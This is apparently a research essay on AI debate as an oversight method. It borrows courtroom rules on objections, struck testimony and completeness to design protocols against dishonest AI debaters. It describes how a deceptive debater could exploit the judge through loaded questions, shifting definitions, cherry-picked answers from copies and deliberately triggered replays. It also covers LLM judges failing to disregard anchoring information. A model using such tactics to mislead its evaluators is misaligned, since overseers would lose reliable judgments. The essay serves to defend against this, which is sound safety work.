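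In the first experiment, the sustained objection removed about three quarters of the increase in guilty verdicts that the admission had caused, but less than half of the increase in certainty. The remaining difference in verdicts, 22% against 16%, could be due to chance, but the difference in certainty was statistically significant. It isn't clear how much the instruction to disregard contributed, because the static alone brought guilty verdicts down to 24%. In many other experiments, mock jurors have not fully disregarded what a judge told them to ignore.

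A lawyer could also use these figures to decide whether to object. If the judge sustains the objection with probability p, the expected rate of guilty verdicts is 22p + 51(1 − p) per cent. If p is greater than 9/29, or about 31%, this is lower than the 42% expected from staying silent. If the rise from 42% to 51% was due to chance and an overruled objection does no harm, it is always worth objecting.

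An AI debater that had to object in front of the debate judge would face the same choice. Training might teach an honest debater not to object to a loaded question whenever it doubted the referee would agree. The debater would then stay silent most often on difficult subjects, where referees are least reliable and the debate judge most needs help.

### Keeping the argument from the jury

Courts avoid part of this dilemma by hearing arguments about evidence where the jury can't listen. Rule 103(d) requires judges, as far as practicable, to run a jury trial so that inadmissible evidence "is not suggested to the jury by ...". Before 2011, the federal rule gave "asking questions in the hearing of the jury" as an example of such means. The committee removed those words when it rewrote the rules in plainer language, but it intended no change in meaning. Minnesota's version of the rule, as published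 by the state legislature, includes them.

The committee explains in its notes that excluding evidence is likely to be pointless if the jury finds out about it anyway. It warns that a lawyer could use a series of questions "to waft into the jury box" the matter the judge means to keep out. This could happen even if the judge sustained an objection to every question.

vLex's *§ 6.10 Hearings Out of the Jury's Presence* lists several ways to prevent it. At a sidebar conference, the lawyers go up to the judge's bench and argue quietly, out of the jury's hearing. The judge can also send the jury out and hold a hearing. Or a lawyer can file a motion in limine, which asks the judge to rule on a piece of evidence in advance, usually before the trial starts. Once the judge has ruled definitively, Rule 103(b) lets the losing side appeal without repeating its objection in front of the jury.

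A lawyer who loses such an argument can make an offer of proof, which tells the judge what the excluded evidence would have shown. Without one, an appeal court cannot tell whether the ruling was a mistake. vLex's *§ 6.03. Offers of Proof* recommends making the offer out of the jury's hearing too, because the jury would otherwise learn what the judge had just excluded.

A sidebar often comes too late, because the jury has already heard the question. The jurors can also see the lawyers conferring, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that a long delay may make jurors focus on the testimony. A motion in limine avoids both problems, but only for questions that a lawyer anticipates.

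### An objection rule for AI debate

In a written debate, the referee could rule on every question in advance, including questions nobody anticipated. The proposal is that debaters make their objections, and the referee decides them, where the debate judge can't see.

The questioner would send its question to the referee and the other debater, along with any grounds it had to submit. The other debater could object by naming the presupposition it disputes. The referee would allow the question, refuse it or send it back for rewording. The debate judge would see only the final question and its answer, with no sign that anyone had objected. For example, if the dishonest debater asked how much of the rise comes from the bubble, the honest debater would object to the presupposition that the level rises. The referee would send the question back, and the dishonest debater might change it to "Does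 the level rise?" The debate judge would read this question and the honest debater's explanation of why the answer is no.

The rule also has to cover objections that the referee overrules. Otherwise, if an overruled objection makes testimony more persuasive, an honest debater would be harmed whenever the referee wrongly rejected one of their objections. For the same reason, the text of objections shouldn't count against a debater's length limit.

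Debaters could easily get around the rule in their own statements. A dishonest debater could say, "My opponent tried to stop me asking where the extra water goes," which would reveal the question to the debate judge and suggest that the honest debater had something to hide. The referee should therefore remove any mention of objections, rulings or refused questions. The dishonest debater could still assert that there is extra water, because its opponent can attack an assertion directly.

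To help correct the referee's mistakes, a debater whose question was refused could explain what it hoped to show, as a lawyer does in an offer of proof. The referee could then reconsider or suggest a wording that it would allow. The system would save every question, objection and ruling in a log that the debate judge never sees. Developers could review the log to measure how often the referee makes mistakes, much as an appeal court reviews the record of a trial.

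In the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed, all of this could happen when a debater quotes an exchange to the debate judge, so the referee would have to rule only on quoted questions.

### What the debate judge would lose

Under this rule, the debate judge would no longer learn who asks improper questions, and that could help identify the dishonest debater. Suppose that dishonest debaters ask improper questions in 30% of debates and honest debaters do so in 10%. If only debater A has asked one, the probability that A is the dishonest debater rises from 50% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The 0.27 is the chance that a dishonest A asks one (0.3) and an honest opponent doesn't (0.9), and the 0.07 is the chance that an honest A asks one (0.1) and a dishonest opponent doesn't (0.7).

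Training would probably weaken this clue. If improper questions made the debate judge trust debaters less, dishonest debaters would learn to avoid the ones that the referee can catch. A larger share of sustained objections would then come from honest mistakes and errors by the referee. Dishonest debaters would also have a reason to object to nearly everything, since each objection the referee wrongly sustained would make the honest debater look bad.

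It is also doubtful that people use the clue well. When the judge sustained the objection, the mock jurors who read the rape trial could have blamed the cross-examiner, but they still found the expert less credible. Gibbs, Sigal and colleagues (1989), in *Cross‐examination of the expert witness*, showed 91 students a video of a defence lawyer cross-examining a psychologist. They thought the lawyer was least effective when he was hostile and asked leading questions, or when he did neither. Hostile questioning can therefore backfire, but the students seem to have been judging the lawyer's performance more than his fairness.

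A compromise would be to give the debate judge a count of each side's refused questions, but not the questions. This would hide the false claims from the judge, but the judge might rely on the count instead of weighing the arguments. An honest debater that asked more questions, or harder ones, could lose on the count alone. It seems better to withhold the count too and have the protocol separately penalize improper questions and groundless objections, which a debater could otherwise make without penalty.

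Researchers could test the rule by running the same debates twice, once with objections visible to the debate judge and once with them hidden, and comparing how often the judge picks the right answer. They would need about 600 debates in each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points, which is affordable when the debaters and the debate judge are all models. The honest debater should ask half of the improper questions. If only dishonest debaters asked them, a debate judge who could see the objections could do well just by voting against whoever had broken the rules.

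## Whether a judge can disregard a question once it is struck

A referee that reads every question in advance will still approve some bad ones. It may overlook a presupposition, or accept grounds that later turn out to be false. By the time the mistake is found, the debate judge has already read the question.

### Striking and the presumption that juries obey

In an American court, a lawyer whose objection comes too late can ask the trial judge to strike the question and its answer, so that the jury may not use them. The court reporter's transcript normally keeps the words, because an appeal court may need to review the ruling. The lawyer can also ask for an instruction to disregard. If that seems inadequate, the last resort is a mistrial, after which the case may start again with a new jury. Courts have been extremely hesitant to grant one because of the cost, according to Sandberg, Neal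 and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

Appeal courts presume that jurors obey these instructions, with rare exceptions. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to trust jurors to ignore an inadmissible confession. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it refused to trust them to use a confession against the defendant who made it but not against a co-defendant.

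Many judges don't believe the presumption that jurors follow instructions to disregard what they have heard. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction". The law professor Sklansky collects other judges' comparisons in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*. One likens such an instruction to throwing a skunk into the jury box and telling the jurors not to smell it.

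Courts' doubts about instructions to disregard can hurt defendants as much as the presumption that juries follow them. Sandberg and colleagues describe the case of John Poole, who was sentenced to life in prison at eighteen. His lawyer had not objected to an inadmissible statement in which Poole's uncle implicated him. An appeal court excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. If the lawyer had asked for the instruction, an appeal court would probably have presumed that the jury followed it.

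### What jurors do with evidence they should ignore

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not reliably remove the effect. The effects ranged from small to large, so the average is a poor guide to any particular trial. Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence.

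Whether people can disregard struck evidence may depend heavily on why it was struck. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which students read about a man on trial for murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The case against him was weak apart from a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself. Among students who never learned of the call, 24% voted to convict, compared with 79% when the judge admitted it. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had no warrant, 55% still voted to convict, but only 24% did when the judge excluded it because nobody could make out the words.

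The students in the last group may have discounted the recording on their own, not because the judge told them to, since a sensible person would give an inaudible recording little weight even without an order. But a recording made without a warrant still captures a man incriminating himself, so ignoring it means setting aside something that looks true.

People may still be influenced by a remark after hearing a good reason to disregard it. In a 1994 experiment, students rated a teaching assistant's niceness out of ten after another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, had said something bad about her. The average rating was 9.33 among students who heard nothing bad and 6.58 among those who heard only the remark. When the speaker added that she probably shouldn't have said it, the average was 6.71, so almost none of the effect was removed. When the speaker explained that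 she had been thinking of someone else, the average was 8.09, which removed a little over half of the effect.

Giving jurors a reason to disregard evidence doesn't always help. In a 1995 experiment by Pickel, mock jurors disregarded a defendant's earlier conviction when the judge simply told them to, but not when the judge also explained the law. Studies may disagree partly because explaining the law isn't the same as giving jurors a reason to doubt the evidence.

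Fein and colleagues (1997) gave mock jurors a reason to doubt the motives of whoever had supplied the information. In one study, a defence lawyer questioned in a newspaper article why the press had printed incriminating material. In another, the lawyer's objection suggested why the prosecutor had introduced inadmissible testimony. In both studies, verdicts were similar to those of people who had never received the information. Neither a trial judge nor a referee could make such a suggestion without appearing biased. The honest debater could make one, but so could the dishonest debater, even about a good question.

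Instructions to disregard evidence can also backfire. In a 1959 study, thirty mock juries considered a claim by a passenger injured in a car crash. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when the driver was insured. Juries that heard about the insurance and were then told to disregard it awarded an average of $46,000. With only thirty juries split between three versions, the size of the increase is uncertain, but some later experiments also found that instructions backfired.

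Wistrich and colleagues give three explanations for these failures. First, people may not want to ignore something they think is true, and may resent being told to. Second, trying not to think of something requires checking whether one is thinking of it. Third, information changes how people interpret what they learn afterwards, and that interpretation can outlast the information. In one experiment, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After learning that all the notes were fake, those with high scores still expected to do well on a real test, and those with low scores still expected to do badly.

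The last explanation is the most worrying for a debate. A judge who has accepted that there is extra water may interpret the next five statements based on that assumption. Forgetting the question later wouldn't undo those interpretations.

### Four ways to help jurors disregard evidence

Sandberg and colleagues tested whether extra help could make an instruction to disregard work. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. They also learned that he had an old conviction, which the judge told them to disregard. The researchers tried four aids:

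- Participants committed at the start to disregarding inadmissible evidence.
- They gave advice on how future jurors could disregard it.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be very relevant.
- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

The first study spread 322 people across all sixteen combinations of four aids, about twenty per combination. Of the fifteen main effects and interactions tested, only the interaction of all four aids was significant (p = 0.03), and the researchers concluded that the full set worked best. But even if none of the aids did anything, fifteen independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

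That interaction also doesn't show that four aids are better than none. In the usual form of effect coding, the method named in the paper, each aid counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the interaction is the product of the four numbers. The product is +1 for people who received zero, two or four aids and −1 for people who received one or three. The significant result is therefore a difference between even and odd numbers of aids, which is most easily explained by chance.

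A second study, with 624 new participants, compared the full set directly with a plain instruction.

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Old conviction, no objection | 44.7% |
| Old conviction, plain instruction to disregard | 46.5% |
| Old conviction, instruction and all four aids | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.371). The aids worked significantly better than the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which tests for a difference in one direction. That choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the ordinary two-tailed value is 0.098. They also describe people given the plain instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

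A more basic problem is that the old conviction hardly affected the verdicts (p = 0.823). If it had no effect, participants had nothing to disregard, and the study couldn't show whether the aids helped them do so. The lowest conviction rate was below even that of people who never heard of the old conviction. This may instead mean that the aids made people more lenient, since one aid was a defence lawyer's argument that the prosecution had a weak case. The study had no group that received the aids without hearing of the old conviction, so it couldn't test this.

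The participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the second study, did not deliberate, and were given no attention checks. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the aids aren't ready for use in courts. The study gives designers of AI debates little reason to copy the aids.

### Professional judges

When there is no jury, courts presume that trial judges can ignore inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 sitting American judges, using seven invented cases. In one, a schoolteacher had lost his right arm in a road accident. The judges presided over a failed settlement conference, then set the damages for his pain and suffering. Some learned at the conference how much he had demanded. They were also reminded in the materials that settlement talks were not admissible at trial.

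| Demand at the conference | Average award | Average award without a stated sum | Median award | Median without a stated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | $612,000 | $1,396,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $10 million | $2,210,000 | $808,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

Both demands had a significant effect. A few very large awards pull up the averages, so they exaggerate how much a typical judge moved, but the medians moved in the same direction. A number in a loaded question could be dangerous for the same reason. A debate judge who reads "How much of the four-millimetre rise comes from the bubble?" and later disregards it might still think of four millimetres when estimating the change in level.

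The judges also failed to ignore conversations between a client and a lawyer, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. In some of these cases, they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. They were better able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer, and they managed to ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Wistrich and colleagues note that both of these cases directly involved constitutional rights. Perhaps judges have more practice with such rules or care more about them, but two cases are too few to tell.

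The paper recommends that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not also decide the case. It also favours jury trials, because a judge can keep information from jurors but not from himself or herself. The same reasoning supports separating the referee from the debate judge.

### The case for instructions

Sklansky thinks pessimists about instructions to disregard evidence have gone too far. Jurors only have to avoid relying on the evidence, as judges do whenever a legal rule makes some facts irrelevant. They don't have to forget it, which nobody can do on command. An instruction can also be useful without working perfectly. If it makes jurors rely less on misleading evidence, the remaining error may be small compared with all the other errors in a trial.

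Sklansky lists 33 published experiments on mock jurors in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. Many of the experiments had flaws that made instructions look less effective than they were. Some compared jurors who received an instruction only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which tests whether the instruction worked perfectly but not whether it helped. Others used incoherent instructions, or treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect.

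Most of the experiments also left out deliberation. In one that included it, an instruction to disregard inadmissible police testimony appeared fully effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who didn't. Jurors remind one another not to discuss forbidden evidence. A lone debate judge gets no such reminders, although judges on a panel might remind one another.

Sklansky's argument is persuasive for trials, where the practical alternatives are often a mistrial or nothing. It is weaker for AI debate, where training rewards a debater for finding whatever influence a question keeps after it is struck. An instruction to disregard the question may be good enough for an occasional accident but much too weak against a debater that has learned to exploit that influence. Suppose the referee eventually strikes 90% of loaded questions. If striking removed their whole effect,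 a dishonest debater would keep only 10% of what it could gain by asking them. If half the effect survived, it would keep 55%, with 10% coming from the questions that were not struck and 45% from those that were.

### Language models as judges

A language model doesn't resent a judge's order the way a juror might, and it can reread the transcript from the beginning. But the transcript it reads still contains the struck text. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can disregard a loaded question in a debate, so the nearest evidence comes from models that graded or checked other work.

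*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that graded twenty fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also saw a note describing the text as a revision and giving its revision number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note than without it. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The note included other details, so the score may not have caused the whole drop.

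The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision details. On the one summary tested, the note lowered the grade by 0.43 points without this instruction and 0.46 points with it. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 no longer graded more harshly after a note with a score of 1 than after one with a score of 3.9, but it still graded more harshly than when there was no note. A debate judge might similarly stop relying on the content of a struck question and still think less of the debater it was aimed at.

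The same warning, which failed on one summary, worked much better when the same model, GPT-4.1, sorted 219 messages into three categories. The model sometimes saw a wrong label from an earlier check before sorting a message. These wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and by zero with it, though the second figure is uncertain by about five points either way. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant details out.

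Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested a different kind of warning. Their models checked whether answers cited internet standards that a newer standard had replaced. The models could see summaries of both standards and sometimes a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the record's entries, so it wrongly listed some replaced standards as still in force. In some cases, they warned the models that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

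The table shows how many of the 24 errors missing from the record each model caught. It also shows how often each model wrongly flagged the 48 correct answers, where a newer standard had updated the cited one without replacing it.

| Model | Errors caught: no record | Faulty record | Faulty record and warning | False alarms: no record | Faulty record | Faulty record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
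| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

With the faulty record, the models missed errors they could find in the documents. After the warning, three models again caught most of the errors the record had made them miss, though the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The warning also brought back most of their false alarms. Shah and colleagues think these models went back to relying on the documents rather than weighing the record against them case by case.

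The false alarms make a checker less useful, because the record was right about those answers, but under an instruction to disregard the record they would be closer to a sign of success. Such an instruction is meant to make the judge decide as if it had never seen the struck text, including any mistakes it would have made without it. Gemini and GPT-5.5 came very close to doing this, although Shah and colleagues told them only that the record had gaps, not to disregard it.

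That difference may help explain why the two warnings performed so differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues told the model that the details were for tracking and must not influence it. Shah and colleagues gave a true reason to doubt the record, and the model could see the evidence against it. The two warnings differ in much the same way as the missing warrant and the inaudible recording in Kassin and Sommers' experiment. The tasks and models also differed, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

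A model's explanation won't reveal whether it has disregarded a struck question. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on choosing between pairs of answers with irrelevant labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)". On factual questions, swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, the change for Claude-3-Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its written reasons. A debate judge's statement that it ignored a struck question would therefore be weak evidence that it did.

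These findings apply to debate only by analogy. A judge may trust a loaded question less than an earlier score or an official record, because the question comes from a debater who wants to win while the other two look like neutral information. But a presupposition may be harder to notice than a score, and so harder to set aside. A direct test would give the same debate to four copies of a judge: one without the question, one with it, one with it struck, and one with the instruction to disregard but no question. Sandberg and colleagues lacked this last comparison.

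### The delete-or-replay rule

The proposal for AI debate is to replace the judge rather than ask it to disregard anything. If the referee strikes a question that the judge has already read, the operators would delete the question and everything that depends on it, then give the corrected transcript to a fresh judge. If deletion would badly damage the debate, they would instead replay it from just before the question, also with a fresh judge.

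For a model, a fresh judge means a new copy that has not read the original transcript. The operators must also discard any notes, scores or provisional verdicts the first copy wrote. Otherwise, a low score caused by the struck question could influence the new copy, much as the earlier scores did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

Deleting only the question would leave most of the problem in place. Suppose the dishonest debater asked, "Where does the extra water go when the bubble opens?" and the referee struck it several turns later. The table lists what else the referee might need to strike.

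| Later text | Example | What the operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "It spreads across the surface." | Delete it |
| Corrective answer | "There is no extra water." | Delete it, but let the debater reuse its reasons |
| Quotation | "My opponent told you where the extra water goes." | Delete it |
| Echo | "The extra water is heavier than the air was." | Delete it, or have the debater assert openly that there is extra water |
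| Calculation | "Twenty cubic centimetres of extra water raise the level by four millimetres." | Delete the result, and keep any figures that have their own support |
| Rebuttal | "My opponent's extra water cannot exist, because the cube displaces its own weight." | Delete it unless it answers a claim that remains |
| Change of plan | The honest debater drops a point about density to deal with the question | Replay, because there is no text to delete |

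The corrective answer should be struck along with the question, even though it is true. "There is no extra water" makes little sense without the question, and a judge who reads it will wonder who suggested that there was. But the explanation behind the answer may be the honest debater's best argument, so that debater should get its text allowance back and be able to give the explanation in a separate statement.

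The referee has to follow what each statement relies on, because searching for the words "extra water" would miss many of these passages. A later statement might refer to "the surplus" or say that the glass is four millimetres fuller. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that the glass will overflow both because of the extra water and because the water will expand as it warms. The second reason is probably wrong, but it doesn't depend on the struck question, so the claim should stay with only that reason attached. In general, a statement stays if it still has a complete line of support after the deletion.

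Debaters could make this easier by listing what each statement relies on as they write it. They would have reasons to cheat, so each should be able to challenge the other's list where the debate judge can't see. The operators could also check their work by asking another model to read the corrected transcript and guess what the missing question assumed. If it guesses extra water more often than a model reading a similar debate that never included the question, some trace probably remains. The comparison is necessary because an argument that the level rises may suggest extra water even without the question.

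Deletion becomes less reliable as more passages depend on the struck question. If there are six such passages and the referee finds each one 95% of the time, about 26% of corrected transcripts will still contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). The number of dependent passages can grow with delay, since a question that at first affected only its answer may have shaped the whole debate by the end.

Replay avoids the search, but it requires that no participant remember the question. Model debaters can return to their state before it was asked. The dishonest debater may ask a similar question again, but the referee now knows what to look for. If the question came at turn three of ten, the replay takes about eight more turns of computing, which is trivial compared with a mistrial.

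A losing debater might ask a loaded question on purpose to get a second chance. The referee should therefore choose between deletion and replay by a fixed rule, such as replaying whenever deletion would remove more than a fifth of a later turn. A debater that caused a replay should carry its penalty into the new round. Throwing the debate away would be worse, because a debater that expected to lose could avoid the loss by asking a loaded question. Only the verdict on the corrected or replayed debate should count towards the reward.

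A human judge can't be made to forget a struck question, so the debate needs a second person to read the corrected transcript. If nobody else is available, an instruction to disregard the question is better than nothing. The referee should give it immediately and explain what is wrong with the claim, as in "Nothing in the debate so far shows that there is extra water." Mock jurors responded better to that kind of reason than to a technicality, so "That question broke the rules" would probably be less effective. The operators should also log the verdict as coming from a judge who had read the question.

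## Holding a debater to its answers

Most of the rules proposed so far restrict the questioner. If they are too strict, they would help the dishonest debater, because a direct question is often the only way to make a vague opponent say what it means. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but dishonest debaters kept evading challenges with ambiguous wording, so the researchers introduced cross-examination of copies of a debater.

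### An iceberg with two displacements

One example comes from a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater writes that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside. The argument relies on two claims, that the displacement increases and that an increase makes the water spill over. Each claim is true on some reading of "displacement", but no single reading makes both true.

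The ice cube from earlier shows why. It contains 80 cubic centimetres of ice and 20 of air, and it displaces 73.6 cubic centimetres of water. Suppose the bubble is entirely below the waterline and fills with water when it opens. Before it opens, 53.6 cubic centimetres of ice and all 20 of air are below the surface. Afterwards the cube floats lower, with 73.6 cubic centimetres of ice below the surface.

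| What "displacement" covers | Before (cm³) | After (cm³) | "It increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 53.6 | 73.6 | True | False |
| The ice and the air | 73.6 | 73.6 | False | True |

The dishonest debater can claim to have meant only the ice when the honest debater attacks the first step, and the whole iceberg when it attacks the second. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch to the judge in so few characters didn't work reliably. Asking for a definition mid-dispute may not help either, since the dishonest debater can give whichever one suits the step under attack.

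Questioning copies of the opponent removes that choice. The operators restore each copy to the moment just after the opponent wrote the statement, and the honest debater asks it whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. The copies don't know which step the honest debater will attack. If they usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater quotes this and attacks the second step. If they usually answer "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first, because the air has left the iceberg and can't have sunk with it. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

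The same method works on the prime-counting debate. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If that second range leaves out 5, it contains only one prime, 7, and if it includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. A copy of the debater has to say whether the range includes 5 before it knows which objection is coming.

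Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two for experiments with people. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed a definition to suit the dispute, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then reads everything and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenging team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method, and a team that expects to lose can challenge without any suspicion and win half the time by guessing.

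### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. With perfect play, ordinary debate can answer any question in PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory). Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. For problems in NEXP, every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

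For example, suppose a short program specifies which points are linked in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. Her proof would be a list of about 10³⁰ colours, which is too long for her to write down or for the judge to read.

In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask Alice for the colours of two linked points, one after the other. Alice would only have to name two different colours, even without a complete colouring in mind. With cross-examination, Bob asks a different copy of Alice about each point, and neither copy knows about the other question. If the copies all answer from the same faulty colouring, Bob asks about two linked points that share a colour. If they answer from different colourings, he can ask several copies about one point until two disagree. In both cases the judge only has to compare two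 colours. If Alice is right, her copies can all use the first valid colouring in alphabetical order, and Bob will find no error.

This type of colouring problem is as hard as any in NEXP. The iceberg is a similar problem on a smaller, everyday scale, because writing out the full meaning of the dishonest debater's argument would take more text than the judge can read. With copies, the debater has to settle on a meaning but doesn't have to write it all out.

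The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and has unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know which linked pair to ask about. Real debaters will meet arguments too large for either of them to check. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) makes a similar point about ordinary debate, which reaches a smaller complexity class if one counts only problems that a human with limited time can verify.

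Training might also never settle on stable strategies. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another while its opponent can't predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one would gain by changing.

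### Fishing for a bad answer

A dishonest debater can misuse the procedure against an honest one, because it may ask a question about ten times and quote only the answer it likes. Suppose it asks ten copies of the honest debater where the extra water goes. Nine reply that there is no extra water, and one replies that it spreads across the surface. The debate judge sees only that one reply, and the rules don't require the questioner to mention the other nine.

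The record rule would block that question, since nobody has shown that there is extra water. But a debater can also fish with fair questions, such as "Does the bubble affect how much water the cube displaces?" A copy that compares the cube with a solid one will say yes, because a cube with a bubble is lighter. A copy that compares the cube before and after the bubble opens will say no. Both answers are true, and the dishonest debater can quote the "yes" as evidence that the water level changes.

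Limiting the questioner to one try would stop this, but it would also protect debaters who really are inconsistent. If a debater switches between two meanings of "displacement", the switch shows up only when several copies answer. Courts have a similar problem with lawyers who quote only the part of a witness's statement that helps their case, and they mostly respond by letting the jury hear the rest.

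### What courts do about half an answer

The simplest remedy is redirect examination. After cross-examination, the lawyer who called the witness may ask more questions, usually only about matters the other side just raised. If a physicist has answered yes to the question about the bubble, that lawyer can ask, "Does that make the level rise when the ice melts?" and the physicist can explain why it doesn't.

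Redirect may come long after the damaging answer, but the rule of completeness, Federal Rule of Evidence 106, lets the other side act at once. When a party introduces part of a statement, its opponent can insist that the court immediately hear the rest, along with any related statement, if considering the part alone would be unfair. Until an amendment in December 2023, the rule covered only writings and recordings (John Marshall Law School, 2023). It now covers all statements, including unrecorded spoken ones (Pennsylvania Courts, 2025), and applies even if the missing part is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that courts would normally exclude. *Colo. R. Evid. 106*, an annotated copy of Colorado's identical rule, cites a 2003 decision that says the rule is meant to prevent a party from distorting the picture by introducing evidence selectively.

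Pennsylvania also has a completeness rule for depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. If one side offers part of a deposition, the other may require it to introduce everything relevant to that part. Depositions are probably the closest legal equivalent to questioning a debater's copies, since the jury isn't present and lawyers later choose what to quote. But a completeness rule helps only a party that knows what is missing. Lawyers for both sides can normally attend a deposition or read the transcript, while an honest debater may never learn what nine of its copies said.

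Since December 2024, Rule 613(b) in U.S. courts has normally barred a lawyer from introducing outside evidence of a witness's earlier inconsistent statement until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny it. *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement* shows that the previous version required this chance but didn't require it to come first. The rule doesn't cover statements by the opposing party. A debater is a party, so designers who copied the rule exactly would leave debaters unprotected. Debaters arguably need the protection more than most witnesses, because two answers of 200 characters can easily look inconsistent when they aren't.

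English law goes further and requires lawyers to tell a witness which parts of the witness's account they dispute. In Browne v Dunn (1893), Browne sued a solicitor for libel over a document in which neighbours had asked the solicitor to take legal action against Browne. Several of the neighbours testified that the document was genuine. Browne's lawyer didn't challenge this in cross-examination, but later argued to the jury that the document was a sham. The House of Lords held that this was unfair, because a party that means to dispute a witness's account has to put the dispute to the witness first. English barristers' duty to raise serious allegations in cross-examination follows the same principle.

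### Show every answer and allow one reply

Under the proposed rule for AI debate, a debater who quotes a copy's answer must show every answer that copies gave to that question, and the debater being questioned may add one reply. The operators' software should record the answers so that the questioner can't leave any out.

A questioner could try to get round this by changing a word each time and calling every version a new question. The referee should treat all questions about the same point in the same statement as one question. It should also group answers that mean the same thing, so that the debate judge could read one example from each group with a count, such as "nine of ten copies said there is no extra water". Ten full answers could run to 2,000 characters, eight times the length Barnes and colleagues allow for a whole argument.

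The counts would help the judge tell a slip from a real inconsistency. If an honest debater's copies answer carelessly 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of three or more careless answers in ten is about 1%. If a dishonest debater's copies choose between two meanings at random, the chance that each meaning appears at least three times is about 89%. An honest questioner therefore loses little by showing the judge every answer, though its case would be weaker against a dishonest debater whose copies contradict themselves only once in ten tries, since the judge might take the contradiction for a slip.

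The independence assumption matters because if a loaded question reliably fools the model, all ten copies will accept the false presupposition. Showing every answer will then make the mistake look like a firm commitment, so the rule can't replace the referee's check on the question.

The reply serves the same purpose as redirect examination in court. The current debater should write it, because a copy can't know how the questioner will use its answer. An honest debater might write, "One copy accepted a false premise. The cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same amount, so there is no extra water." The reply should have the same 200-character limit as an answer and should address only the question and the answers. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a comparable rule in American school debating. Speakers may not introduce new arguments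 in their closing speeches, which stops a team from saving its best point until nobody can answer it. One former debater who responded to that post suggested a looser version for AI debate, which would allow a late argument if it responds directly to something new.

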